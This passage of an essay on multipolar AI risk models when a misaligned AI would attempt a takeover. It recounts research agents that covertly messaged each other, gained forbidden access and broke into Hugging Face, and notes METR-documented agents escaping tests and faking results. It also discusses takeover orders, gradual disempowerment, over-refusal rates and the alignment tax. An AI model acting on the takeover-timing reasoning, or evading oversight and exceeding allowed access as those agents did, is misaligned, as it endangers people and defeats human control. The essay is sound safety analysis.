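| Comparable to a crime | An AI in charge of a company embezzles money | 90% |
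| Major damage | An AI blows up an enemy building after hiding its plan from everyone | 60% |
| Failed takeover | An AI tries to take over the world and fails | 20% |

The attack on Hugging Face probably belongs in the second row. It fits the exception in the debate, since the agents wanted to pass a test within a limited time and had little reason to care what happened afterwards. The agents were also near-copies of one another, so people can get a warning even when systems vary little. But the attack doesn't refute Hubinger's prediction, which was about systems that conceal a long-term goal and wait. If such systems exist, people wouldn't hear about them while they waited.

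### The system that acts early

Saklakov's model helps show when a system would stop waiting. In each period, the system earns a reward r for carrying on with its work, and there is a probability p that people shut it down for good. It discounts future rewards by a factor γ per period, so a γ close to 1 means it cares a lot about the future. Staying under human control is then worth

r / (1 − γ(1 − p))

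and seizing control, at a one-time cost C, is worth

γr / (1 − γ) − C

With r = 1, γ = 0.99 and a 1 percent chance of shutdown per period, staying is worth about 50 and seizing control is worth 99 minus the cost. The system therefore does better by seizing control if the cost is less than about 49.

Saklakov assumes that any attempt to seize control succeeds, which rules out warning shots. Suppose instead that an attempt can fail, that a system that fails gets nothing, and that there is no other penalty for trying. With the same numbers, the system should try only if its chance of success is above 51 percent. Now suppose its developer replaces models often, so that the chance of shutdown is 20 percent per period. Not trying is then worth 4.8, and the system should try if its chance of success is above about 5 percent. Most attempts with so low a chance of success would fail, and people could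 see them fail.

If a system has a 20 percent chance of being replaced each period, and each replacement has a 90 percent chance of sharing its goal, then the chance of a replacement with a different goal is only 2 percent per period. The system should then wait until its chance of success is above 34 percent. So successive models have more reason to gamble early when their goals are unrelated, as Hubinger's argument implies.

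A growing number of competitors has a similar effect. Suppose a system has a 1 percent chance of overpowering people today, and would then have to beat all the other systems to achieve its goal. If its chance against people doubles every year while the number of equally matched systems grows by half, its overall chance of success rises from 1 percent to about 5.6 percent in six years, so it should wait. If the number of systems doubles every year while its chance against people grows by half, its overall chance falls to 0.75 percent after one year, so it should attack now, despite about a 99 percent chance of failing.

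These calculations assume that systems make calculated decisions and know their chances of success. They also treat an early attack as good news, although a failed attack could still kill many people. Saklakov leaves open whether several misaligned systems would cooperate or compete, so the model can't show how often a system would wait for allies instead of attacking early.

### How developers responded in 2026

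Warnings help only if people act on them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed several signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI's technical report gives the dates.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board, and some forbidden internet access | Training and testing continued |
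| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents using the software store to communicate | On-call staff advised that the test run didn't need to stop |
| 4–6 July | Heavy use by agents crashed the store, and staff found that someone had gained administrator access | Took the store offline, fixed the weakness and restarted the tests on 7 July |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led staff to connect the agents to the break-in at Hugging Face | Stopped the tests and contacted Hugging Face |
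| 23–25 July | The investigation continued | Shut down the research model and related models, and stopped training them |

OpenAI treated the early signs mainly as security faults. It repaired the software store in early July, but the agents had built a new message board by 8 July, one day after the tests restarted. The repair didn't change what training had taught them to do. OpenAI says its incident-response leaders didn't realise at the time how significant the agents' communication was.

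OpenAI responded much more strongly once its agents had harmed another company. This bears on a 2020 disagreement about how bad a warning has to be to get people's attention. One participant thought it might take deaths or millions of dollars in losses, while the commenter thought evidence that convinced experts could be enough. OpenAI made repairs in response to evidence that stayed inside the company, and withdrew the model because of the break-in at Hugging Face. The stronger response did not require deaths, but it did require someone outside OpenAI to notice the harm. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible.

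OpenAI has since promised stronger isolation for its research systems, closer monitoring of agents' reasoning, changes to training and a more centralised process for handling incidents. It also reports, from its own preliminary results, that the instructions and software it uses in its products can make agents over 100 times less likely to break into systems during these tests. Those instructions would not protect anyone from a model that runs without them, as the agents in July did.

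Other developers have had failures too. According to The Decoder, METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically, have independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones, and let those researchers run the models and examine the training data.

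The Hugging Face investigation fell short of that. Wijk and colleagues couldn't run the research model, and how its behaviour arose in training was outside the scope of their work. OpenAI published some of its own findings on this but removed details about the model's training from the independent report to protect its intellectual property. A competitor that trains its agents in a similar way would need those details to know whether its agents are likely to behave the same way.

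## What goes wrong when every assistant serves its own user

Suppose all five premises hold. People have stopped the trading agent, and the bank, the mill and the baker each have an assistant that does what its owner wants. The mill still wants more for its flour than the baker wants to pay, and one government may still want land that belongs to another. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) points out that aligning AI agents with different people doesn't prevent conflict if those people's interests diverge.

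An aligned system stays within limits that others can accept, but the third premise requires only that assistants serve their users. An assistant could meet that requirement by helping its user ruin a competitor.

### An owner who orders a takeover

The alignment researcher Seth Herd (2024) argued in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* that obedient systems could be enough to cause a catastrophe. He expects the first AGIs to follow orders, because the people in charge of building them like power and prefer their own values to everyone else's. He also thinks obedience is easier to build than good values and lets people correct their mistakes.

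The first owners of an AGI could try to stop anyone else from building one, which researchers call a pivotal act. If AI improves gradually, they would have to break into competitors' computers and then monitor everyone to prevent new projects. The attempt might fail or start a nuclear war, and the owners might not dare to try. If they failed or didn't try, more and more people would get an AGI that can improve itself.

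Eventually, one owner orders their AGI to hide, build self-copying factories, make itself more intelligent, and attack once it has a working weapon. It could do this underground or far from Earth. Herd thinks that the first owner to give such an order would probably win, and that this would tend to be the worst owner, because decent people hesitate to risk mass destruction.

The danger grows with the number of owners. Herd compares the situation to nuclear weapons, which only nine countries have. If each of nine owners had a 0.1 percent chance of ordering their use in any year, the chance that at least one did so within ten years would be about 9 percent. With 1,000 owners, it would be about 63 percent in the first year.

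Someone who gives the order won't necessarily win. If the first premise holds for every later system, others will have time to respond. Herd's argument is mainly a reason to doubt that the premise can keep holding as the number of owners grows.

One reader thought defenders could grow as fast as an attacker because they would also have AGIs. Herd replied that defenders would be slower to start, because decent people would be reluctant to turn the Moon into a factory. Suppose an attacker begins with a millionth of everyone else's resources and doubles them every month. If nobody else grows, the attacker catches up in about 20 months. If the others double theirs every two months, catching up takes about 40 months, and if they grow just as fast, the attacker never catches up. The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether anyone could hide an industrial build-up for several years.

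Another reader pointed out that if a surprise attack would succeed, the first owner could use the same abilities to stop all later projects, so such a pivotal act couldn't be so difficult. Herd answered that success might still be bloody, and that the worst owner might be the one to achieve it. After the discussion, he came to expect that the first groups with AGIs would probably attempt a pivotal act before the technology spread, even if it was risky. A world with many owners might then not last long.

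### Whether good advice would prevent it

A third reader pointed out that every major owner would have superhuman advice. If fighting would probably end in disaster and a deal would leave most owners better off, their assistants would tell them so, unless the owners ordered them to be quiet. The reader didn't claim to know that such a deal exists, and Herd wasn't sure that it does.

The owners would have a lot to bargain over if AI made the world much richer. If peace made the economy 100 times larger, someone who owned 1 percent of it would end up with as much as the whole economy is worth today. Someone who mainly wants comfort and safety would have little reason to risk that in a war. But someone who values each extra bit of wealth as much as the last would attack for anything better than a 1 percent chance of winning everything.

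Advice is therefore most useful to owners who would otherwise attack out of fear or miscalculation. An owner who simply wants to rule would get honest advice about how to do it. Herd agreed that sharing the gains could keep the peace among the owners of a few AGIs, who could then stop others from getting one. He didn't think this would work if AGIs spread to teenagers and other angry people, who often want to strike first for no good reason. He thought people could survive for a while, but not indefinitely, if a few governments each controlled a superintelligence.

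### When honest advice makes everyone worse off

Sometimes good advice causes the harm. Suppose two companies run chemical plants, each with a loyal assistant that advises it on costs. A company that cuts its safety checks can charge less and take customers from the other. If both cut their checks, neither gains customers, and both pay for more accidents. The table shows each company's yearly profit in millions of pounds.

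| | B keeps its safety checks | B cuts its safety checks |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps its safety checks** | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 4, B earns 12 |
| **A cuts its safety checks** | A earns 12, B earns 4 | A earns 6, B earns 6 |

If B keeps its checks, A earns 12 by cutting its own and 10 by keeping them. If B cuts, A earns 6 by cutting and 4 by keeping. A's assistant therefore recommends cutting checks no matter what B does, and B's assistant gives B the same advice. Each company earns 6, when both could have earned 10 by keeping their checks. The people who live near the plants are also in more danger, which the table doesn't include.

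Neither assistant has disobeyed its owner or made a mistake. Better assistants might make things worse, because they would find savings that a busy manager would miss.

The companies can avoid this if they compete every year and can see what the other does. Suppose each keeps its checks until the other cuts theirs, then cuts its own for good. A company that cuts first gains 2 that year and loses 4 in every later year. It does better to keep its checks as long as it values profit next year at more than a third of the same profit this year.

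Herd's owners don't have this way out, because he assumes that they play only once. Nobody can punish an attacker who has already won.

### Failures with nobody in charge

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes processes that tend to end the same way whichever people or machines carry out each step. Critch's example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person gets distracted, the others keep going and that person soon catches up. Different people may lead at different times. If you want to keep one person away from the restaurant, it may be easier to persuade the whole group to go somewhere else.

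In Critch's main story, companies buy software that manages their staff, and those that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies trade mostly with each other, until they can mine, build and sell without outside help. Their goods are so cheap that regulators find it hard to prove any harm. Eventually these companies use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water. Critch retells the story with software replacing engineers before managers, and again with banks automating themselves instead of falling behind, and both versions end the same way.

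The companies' real goals in this story are opaque results of their training, so it isn't a clean example of loyal assistants failing. If their systems were aligned, shareholders could tell them to leave the drinking water alone. But each company would then be in the same position as the chemical companies. If one used less water, it would lose sales, while everyone would share the benefit.

Critch also imagines two countries that set up AI systems to detect an attack and retaliate automatically with everything they have. One system malfunctions, and the resulting war kills everyone. More reliable detectors would make this less likely, and so would a relationship in which neither country depended on such threats. Critch wants both kinds of change, giving AI systems strong preferences against pushing people aside and reducing the competitive pressure on the people who use them.

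Hammond and colleagues use "conflict" for cases like the chemical companies, where agents with different goals fail to cooperate. They use "miscoordination" for failures between agents with the same goal. For example, two ambulance services' assistants might each assume that the other had sent a vehicle. Hammond and colleagues use "collusion" more broadly than most alignment researchers do, to include unwanted cooperation between systems that are supposed to compete. Two supermarkets' assistants, for instance, might learn to keep prices high together, which would benefit their owners at the shoppers' expense.

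Developers could miss all of these problems because, as Hammond and colleagues warned, they test AI systems in isolation. A test of one supermarket's assistant wouldn't show how it behaves when it interacts with the other supermarket's.

### Losing influence one reasonable step at a time

People could also lose control without any attack or accident. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because they depend on people. In the United States, about 60 percent of economic output goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI systems did the work, generated the tax revenue and staffed the army, governments and companies would have less reason to look after people. Oil revenue already makes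 some governments less dependent on their citizens.

This could happen even if every assistant were competent, honest and loyal. Suppose the bakery across the road replaces its staff with machines. The baker's assistant correctly tells her that she will go bankrupt unless she does the same, so she lets her last employee go. His own assistant looks hard for another job for him, but other employers have had the same advice, and he can no longer afford bread.

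Kulveit and colleagues warn that trying to fix one part of the problem can make another worse. A government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, which would let people buy bread again. But people would then rely for their income on a government that no longer needed them. Kulveit and colleagues think this could eventually leave people unable to afford basic needs such as land and energy, and could even lead to human extinction.

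*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that wages may disappear but doubts that everyone would lose power. If AIs earn no wages, all the income will go to the humans who own the machines. If AIs do earn wages, governments can tax those wages. The few dozen people who run the leading countries and AI companies could ask truthful assistants whether they were about to lose control, and the group is small enough to agree on a response. The essay's rough guess is that, if researchers solve alignment, a future where nobody keeps any power is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

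This is a good reply to the claim that everyone would become powerless, but it doesn't do much for the baker's former employee. Suppose wages are 60 percent of a country's income and everyone earns the same wage, while the richest tenth own 70 percent of the capital. The richest tenth then receive 34 percent of all income. If wages disappear and ownership doesn't change, they receive 70 percent. Many of the others could still be richer than before if the economy grew enough, but anyone who owned nothing would depend entirely on the government or on charity. People would survive, but most would lose much of their influence over what happened next.

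Owners might not keep their position either. Kulveit and colleagues mention the English landed aristocracy, which lost power to entrepreneurs despite its strong position at the start of the industrial revolution.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also suggests that people could wait and deal with the problem as it develops, with help from better AI. But according to its best case for worrying, they might not do so if companies sell assistants that flatter their users and play down distant dangers, and most customers prefer them. Those assistants would be somewhat misaligned, although none would be trying to seize power.

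In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that such forecasts include the pressures that make things worse but leave out people's resistance. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812 to protest against power looms, and film and television writers fought for rules on AI in 2023. He also expects countries with different laws and welfare systems to adopt AI at different speeds, so some might keep more human influence than others.

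Jedlička is right that people would probably resist, but they may have limited time to do it effectively. A strike works because an employer needs the strikers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to remove that need. Jedlička also doesn't assume that resistance would go smoothly. He thinks some of the worst disruption could come before advanced AI arrives, from conflict between people who are expecting it.

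### Assistants that refuse to harm others

Developers could build assistants that obey the law and respect other people's interests, even if their owners object. This would reduce the danger that Herd describes. If 990 of the 1,000 owners had systems that would refuse to plan a takeover, the chance that someone would give the order to a system that would obey it in the first year would fall from 63 percent to about 1 percent. The real improvement would be smaller, because the people most likely to give the order would look for a system that obeyed it.

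When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, some were much more cautious about harmful requests than others, which is some evidence that developers can build such limits. But one of Herd's readers pointed out that anyone with a copy of an open model can easily remove its limits without making it much less capable. Another thought the limits would survive only if developers kept the models on their own computers and let customers use them remotely.

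The people who pay for these systems may not want limits. Every method Herd can think of for giving an AI good values would work equally well for making it obey its owner, so he expects many owners to choose obedience.

A system with strong values of its own could cause a different problem. One reader imagined an AI that sabotages dangerous projects to save humanity, although most people don't believe in the danger. When people try to shut it down, it fights them because it thinks they will die without it. An assistant that only refuses to take part in harm is much less likely to end up in such a conflict.

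Refusing to break the law also won't save the chemical companies if the law lets them cut their checks.

### Promises that assistants can keep

The chemical companies could solve their problem by signing a contract in which each agrees to pay a £3 million fine if it cuts its safety checks. Cutting the checks would then earn a company £9 million instead of £10 million if the other company keeps its checks, and £3 million instead of £4 million if the other cuts them too. Both assistants would therefore recommend keeping the checks, while staying as loyal to their own companies as before.

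Kulveit and colleagues recommend developing tools for collective bargaining and AI delegates that can represent people's interests faithfully and keep up with competitors. Such delegates might reach agreements that people would be too slow or suspicious to negotiate themselves, but someone still has to check whether the parties keep their promises.

One of Herd's readers proposed a way to do this for a treaty limiting the use of AI chips. Each chip would count its operations and stop working unless it regularly received a new certificate. The certificate would work only on that chip and only for the next part of its count, so nobody could copy or reuse it. If a country seized the chips, they would soon become useless. Herd doubted that this would stop a technically skilled government that had the chips.

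The evidence on whether AI agents can make reliable agreements is mixed. The agents that attacked Hugging Face found a way to sign their messages but didn't always check the signatures. Human agreements to limit nuclear weapons have helped the world avoid a nuclear war so far, but they involve far fewer parties than agreements among thousands of AGI owners would.

The ability to make binding commitments can also be dangerous. Hammond and colleagues warn about threats, extortion and commitments made by mistake. In Critch's story about automatic retaliation, each country had made a threat that nobody could call off in time.

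### Rules for everyone's agents

A contract between the chemical companies doesn't give their neighbours a say, and the same ability to make deals could help the companies fix prices. People would therefore need regulators and courts that can deal with AI agents too. Hammond and colleagues suggest working out who is responsible when several systems cause harm together, and learning from the regulation of financial markets.

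Some governments have started to consider this problem. *Risks and controls for multi agent systems* (2026), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, covers both agents limited to a fixed scope and general-purpose agents that work under several overlapping authorities. It also examines how governance practices can fail.

There is some historical evidence that rules can work. Jedlička describes how the British government used the Gauge Act of 1846 to settle a dispute between railway companies over track width. Critch notes that companies have sometimes competed to raise their safety standards. But track width is unusually easy to regulate, because once most railways use the same width, a company has little to gain from using another. A chemical company, however, can gain by secretly dropping its safety checks.

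Kulveit and colleagues consider rules that would require human oversight of important decisions or limit what AI systems can own. The more such rules reduce profits, the harder people will try to get around them, and countries that adopt them may fall behind those that don't. The researchers expect these rules to be mostly stopgaps, and think nobody yet has a plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment.

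### What to align assistants to

These problems weaken the case for making assistants simply obedient. If an assistant will do whatever its owner asks, making it more reliable also makes it more useful to someone who wants to take over. Herd wasn't sure he wanted to keep working on this kind of alignment before he better understood where it would lead. But he didn't think refusing would help, because developers will probably build obedient systems anyway.

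The case for aligning assistants within limits that others can accept is as strong as before. Contracts and regulations would be much less useful if the assistants carrying them out were dishonest or ignored their instructions. But developers need to aim for something other than pure loyalty. The baker's assistant should bargain hard with the mill, refuse to cheat it, and make promises that the mill can check. When she is about to replace her last employee because every other bakery has done so, it should also tell her that she might do better to join the other bakers in asking for a rule that binds them all.

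## Which alignment work should come first

A foundation with money for ten more researchers could pay them to work on a leading company's most capable system, or on assistants like the baker's. A simple model shows what the choice depends on. It is only an illustration, since nobody has measured any of its four numbers:

- p is the chance that the first advanced system is aligned.
- w is the chance that a misaligned first system wins before others can respond.
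- q is the chance that enough of the other systems are aligned, if the first one isn't.
- d is the chance that those aligned systems can then hold off the first one.

In the model, people get a good outcome if the first system is aligned. They also get one if it is misaligned but doesn't win at once, enough other systems are aligned, and those systems are strong enough. The chance of a good outcome is therefore

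p + (1 − p)(1 − w)qd

Raising p by one percentage point improves this chance by 1 − (1 − w)qd points. The gain is less than a full point because people might have survived a misaligned first system anyway. Raising q by one point adds (1 − p)(1 − w)d points. A point of q is worth more than a point of p only when

(1 − w)d(1 − p + q) > 1

The table works through two cases, one where defence is weak and one where it is strong.

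| | Weak defence | Strong defence |
|---|---|---|
| First system is aligned (p) | 50% | 20% |
| Misaligned first system wins at once (w) | 30% | 10% |
| Enough others are aligned (q) | 50% | 60% |
| They can hold it off (d) | 60% | 90% |
| Chance of a good outcome | 60.5% | 58.9% |
| Gain from one more point of p | 0.79 | 0.51 |
| Gain from one more point of q | 0.21 | 0.65 |

People are about equally safe in both cases, but the more useful work differs. Raising p by a point helps nearly four times as much as raising q by a point when defence is weak, but raising q helps more when defence is strong.

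The condition also gives two quick tests. Since (1 − w)d can't be more than 1, q has to be larger than p, so aligning the other systems is worth more only if they are more likely to be aligned than the first one. And since 1 − p + q can't be more than 2, (1 − w)d has to be above one-half. Someone who thinks a misaligned leader would beat even well-aligned competitors at least half the time should therefore prefer a point of p, whatever p and q are.

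The evidence doesn't rule out either case. Today's leading developers have similarly capable systems, but nobody knows how long an attack would take, and experience in cyber security so far doesn't settle whether defenders would be strong enough.

### When failures come together

The strong-defence case requires the other systems to be fairly trustworthy even though the first one is not, and shared flaws make that less likely. Suppose there is a chance c that the first system's flaw has spread to the others and made them useless as defenders. If it hasn't spread, the chance that enough of them are aligned is still 60 percent, so q is 0.6(1 − c).

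If c is 50 percent, q falls to 30 percent and the chance of a good outcome falls from 58.9 to 39.4 percent. Work on the other systems is wasted half the time, so a one-point improvement in them raises the chance of a good outcome by 0.32 points instead of 0.65. A one-point increase in p raises it by 0.76 points. Work on the first system becomes more useful than work on the others once c exceeds about 12 percent.

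Lowering c by one point would be worth 0.39. So if half of all flaws spread, reducing the spread helps slightly more, point for point, than improving the other systems' own training.

Researchers can also improve a method that every developer uses, which would raise both p and q. Raising each by one point is worth 1.00 in the weak-defence case and 1.16 in the strong-defence case, more than raising either alone. But if the method has a hidden weakness, every system will have it, so the same work could raise c.

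### What it costs to move each number

A foundation deciding what to fund needs to consider how far its money would raise p or q, as well as how much a point of each is worth. Suppose a leading company already has several hundred people working on its best system, and ten more would raise p by only 0.1 percentage points. The same ten could raise q by 0.5 points because hardly anyone is working on ordinary assistants. In the weak-defence case, they would add 0.08 points to the chance of a good outcome by working on the first system and 0.11 by working on assistants. The foundation should therefore fund the work on assistants, even though a point of p is worth far more than a point of q.

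The two kinds of work partly replace each other, because people have less need of the other systems if the first is aligned, and vice versa. An equal split of effort is therefore not necessarily best. Suppose a government can add a total of 20 points to p and q in the strong-defence case. Putting all of them into q gives a 71.8 percent chance of a good outcome, dividing them equally gives 69.7 percent, and putting them all into p gives 69.2 percent. In practice the first few points of each are probably the easiest to gain, so there is good reason to do some of both.

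### If an aligned first system isn't enough

The biggest omission in the model is that it treats an aligned first system as success. Another company might build a misaligned system the next year, and that system might take the lead. Let m be the chance of this, and suppose the other systems would be as likely to stop the later leader as they would have been to stop a misaligned first one. The chance of a good outcome is then

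p(1 − m + m(1 − w)qd) + (1 − p)(1 − w)qd

If m is 50 percent in the weak-defence case, a point of p is worth 0.40 instead of 0.79, and a point of q is worth 0.32 instead of 0.21. If m is above 58 percent, a point of q is worth more than a point of p. Aligning everyone's assistants is more useful than the simple model suggests, because people may need them even if the first system is aligned. But an aligned first system might help stop later systems, which would lower m.

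The model also treats alignment as all or nothing, and counts survival as a good outcome even if people lose most of their wealth and influence. It treats the four numbers as separate, although one decision can change several of them. A careful developer that spends an extra year on alignment makes its own system safer, but a careless competitor might finish first, which could lower p.

### The alignment tax

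That extra year is an alignment tax, which is whatever a developer gives up in performance, money or time to make a system aligned. The LessWrong reference entry *alignment tax* describes two extremes. With no tax, nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system. With the maximum tax, an aligned system is useless, so people must choose between an unaligned system and none. The real tax is probably somewhere in between, and people can either accept it or try to reduce it.

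*Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, a blog post from the early days of ChatGPT, divides the alignment tax into three kinds. A performance tax means that alignment makes the system worse at something customers want. A development tax is the cost of the researchers, computing power and human feedback needed to align the system. A time-to-deployment tax is the delay that alignment adds before release.

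Developers can express a performance tax as extra computation. If an aligned coding system has to write two programs and keep the better one to match an unaligned system, it needs twice as much computation, a tax of 100 percent. If it has to write four programs for a tenth of its tasks and one for the rest, the tax is 30 percent.

The tax can also be negative. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3, to follow instructions. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* says people preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights to an ordinary GPT-3 with 175 billion, because the ordinary model hadn't been trained to help them. A company would pay for that kind of alignment without any rule requiring it, but it has less commercial reason to train a system to refuse some of its customers' requests.

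### How large the tax is now

*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much general ability reasoning models lose when they are trained to refuse harmful requests. Six existing training methods lowered the average score of a model with 7 billion weights on mathematics, coding and general knowledge by between 1.6 and 5.6 points. The paper's own method lowered it by 0.7 points and raised the average safety score from 44 to 93. The same method raised the general score of a model twice as large by half a point.

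Their method compares two directions at each training step. One direction, s, would make the model safer, and the other, r, would make it better at reasoning. If the two conflict, so that s·r is negative, the method replaces s with

s − (s·r / |r|²) r

Suppose r is (0, 1) and s is (2, −1). The safety step s would move the model two units in a direction that doesn't affect reasoning, but also one unit backwards in reasoning. The formula changes s to (2, 0), which keeps the useful part and drops the backward move. This preserves reasoning almost exactly if the steps are small, but less well if they are large.

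The average scores don't reflect how often a model refuses harmless requests, which customers would notice. In tests for excessive caution, what appears to be the same version of the smaller model refused about 48 percent of harmless requests, compared with 5 percent for the original. Extra training reduced this to 22 percent. A pharmacist whose assistant refuses one in five ordinary questions about doses may well switch to another assistant.

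Other researchers have tried to align models before the usual safety training begins. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) added made-up documents about AI systems behaving well, such as news articles and science fiction, to a model's general training text. These documents were only about 1 percent of the text. The researchers then gave the model scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. For example, an AI system designing its successor could make the successor loyal to the developers or secretly loyal to the system itself.

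The model trained with the extra documents chose the misaligned action 9 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for a model trained without them. On questions about topics the documents hadn't covered, the rate fell from 40 to 6 percent. Much of the difference remained after both models had the same ordinary safety training. The average score across seven tests of ability fell by at most 4 points.

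Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding the documents only in the last tenth of general training, so a developer could try the method on a model it already has instead of starting again. But they tested models with only 6.9 billion weights, and the test was to choose between two written answers, which is much easier than behaving well for months with access to a bank account. Neither this study nor the work on refusals measures how much work it would take to make a very capable assistant loyal to its user.

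Researchers also disagree about whether the tax is unavoidable. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines it as an inevitable loss of general ability and reports that methods for reducing it still leave a slight loss. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a later survey, recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming a trade-off between them. The second view fits the newer results better, since the size of the loss depends on the model, the method and the abilities tested.

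### How high the bar must be

An aligned system has to be both reliable enough and competitive enough. Which of these is harder to achieve depends on how many systems hold power.

Suppose one developer is two years ahead and its first advanced system will decide the outcome. The developer can accept a large loss of performance from alignment, because an aligned system that is half as fast will still be ahead of everyone else's. But the alignment has to work the first time, so a method that fails once in twenty attempts may be far too risky.

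If many developers are close together, an occasional failure may be survivable because people can detect it and correct later systems. The alignment tax then matters much more. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* suggests that even a 10 percent performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, since customers can easily switch. One participant in an online debate similarly argued that the main difference between a world with many AI systems and a world with one is how closely an aligned system has to match unaligned ones. The other participant thought that developers could build many prototypes and weed out the bad ones, but that people might get only one chance to design the institutions that govern AI systems.

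Delay could be the more serious tax for a leading company. According to *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, OpenAI took about nine months to turn GPT-3 into a version that followed instructions, and later took about three months to do the same for a new model. On Epoch AI's index, the leading model has recently stayed in first place for a median of seven weeks. A company that spent three months on alignment while its competitors spent none could easily lose the lead.

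Aligned AI systems that developers use privately for alignment research can be less efficient than those they sell, because they don't have to win customers. Suppose the research needed for each new model would cost 1 percent as much as developing the model if an unaligned system did it. An aligned system that needs 11 times as much computing power would raise that to 11 percent. A developer might accept that, but it would not accept an elevenfold increase in the cost of answering every customer.

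### Comparing the kinds of work

The table matches five kinds of work to the conditions under which each is most useful.

| Work | What it mainly improves | Does most good when | Does least good when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligning the leading developer's research systems | p, and q if later systems inherit the result | The leader could win quickly, or its systems help to build everyone else's | Many capable people already work on it, or another developer gets there first |
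| Making alignment methods cheap for every developer | p and q | Developers want aligned systems but can't afford them | The cheap method has a hidden flaw, or developers ignore it |
| Testing assistants | q | Buyers or developers act on the results | Systems recognise tests, or nobody fixes the faults |
| Keeping systems diverse | c | Developers can align systems separately | Every system is likely to be misaligned anyway |
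| Strengthening defence | d and w | Enough other systems are aligned | The leader wins too quickly, or designs the defences itself |

If the leading company's research systems will choose the training data and write the tests for their successors, aligning those systems protects the successors too. The simple model doesn't include this benefit, which is the strongest reason to start with the research systems even if no company has a decisive lead.

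Some people hope an aligned research system will solve the rest of the problem before anyone deploys more dangerous systems. Barak doubts this in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, partly because he expects companies to be using powerful agents widely by the time an AI can do expert safety research by itself. He also expects safety to depend on many overlapping protections instead of one brilliant idea. A reader objected that an AI scientist could produce many ideas. That is a fair answer to his point about overlapping protections but not to his point about timing, because a hospital, for example, would still need time to install whatever the AI invents.

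Barak uses MD5, a method for checking that nobody has altered a file, to show how slowly people can replace a flawed method. Researchers knew in 1996 that MD5 had weaknesses, and practical attacks appeared in 2004, but many systems were still using it in 2020. Anyone working on cheap alignment methods therefore has to consider how easily others can adopt them. A free method that a small company can add in a week may do more good than a slightly better one that needs a team of specialists.

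Cheap methods look like the best general choice for the foundation's ten researchers, because they help whether the leader or its competitors matter more. The researchers could reduce the danger of a shared flaw by developing two or three methods that work in different ways. Testing each method on models built from different base models and training data would also help.

Testing is useful only if it changes what someone does. If testers find that an assistant obeys instructions hidden in invoices, the developer could fix it, or the baker could buy a different one. Testers can also publish which scenarios each assistant fails, to help the bank choose three with different blind spots.

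Diversity is expensive because each kind of system may need its own alignment work. A government that paid for five separate base models but only one alignment team might get five badly aligned systems. It would do better to pay for variety where shared failure is most dangerous, such as in systems that check large payments or monitor a developer's own agents. Low-stakes systems, such as a bakery's stock assistant, can all use the same model.

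Defensive work can improve both w and d. If hospitals and banks repair their software sooner, a misaligned leader will take longer to win and will be easier to hold off. A one-point improvement in both w and d is worth about 0.33 in the weak-defence case and 0.86 in the strong-defence case, which is more than a one-point improvement in q is worth in either case. Better software security also protects people from ordinary criminals. This work adds less if q is close to zero, because defenders need systems they can trust.

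### What researchers and companies chose in 2025 and 2026

People's priorities largely follow from their guesses about these numbers. Someone who shares MIRI's expectation that a misaligned superintelligence would defeat everyone should put w close to 1. Raising p by a point then adds almost a full point, while raising q by a point adds almost nothing. In 2025, MIRI wanted governments to intervene aggressively, which makes sense if p is also very low and researchers can't raise it in time. Kokotajlo also put the most capable systems first.

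Barak expects people to survive as long as aligned systems are much stronger than unaligned ones, and he puts more weight on the behaviour of many systems. His main research goal is "robust reasonable compliance". He wants systems to follow a detailed specification to the letter where it is clear, and to interpret it as an ordinary person would where it isn't, even if someone is trying to mislead them. The baker's assistant would then ignore an instruction hidden in a supplier's invoice without having to work out what is best for humanity.

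He considers detection more important than refusal, because a person whose question a chatbot refuses as dangerous may find the answer elsewhere. He thinks safety may eventually require more computing power for monitoring a system than for running it. He is less interested in interpretability, the study of how a network works internally, because he expects its explanations to be too unreliable for controlling a system. He still thinks they could help researchers compare training methods.

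Buterin put defence first. Tice and colleagues recommended that developers consider alignment from the start of training as well as at the end. Both proposals are compatible with aligning the leading system, and the disagreement is over what to work on next.

The companies' commitments in 2026 mostly covered their own most capable systems. The changes OpenAI promised after the attack on Hugging Face concerned its own models and agents. In September, OpenAI and five other companies made a set of promises at the White House. Those promises could raise p, but they do much less to raise q unless the companies share methods that smaller developers can use.

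### How far the rules reach

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* reported that each company agreed to monitor its models during training and deployment, and to have both an internal team and an outside auditor or evaluator check that the monitoring works. A board committee at each company would make sure any problems were fixed.

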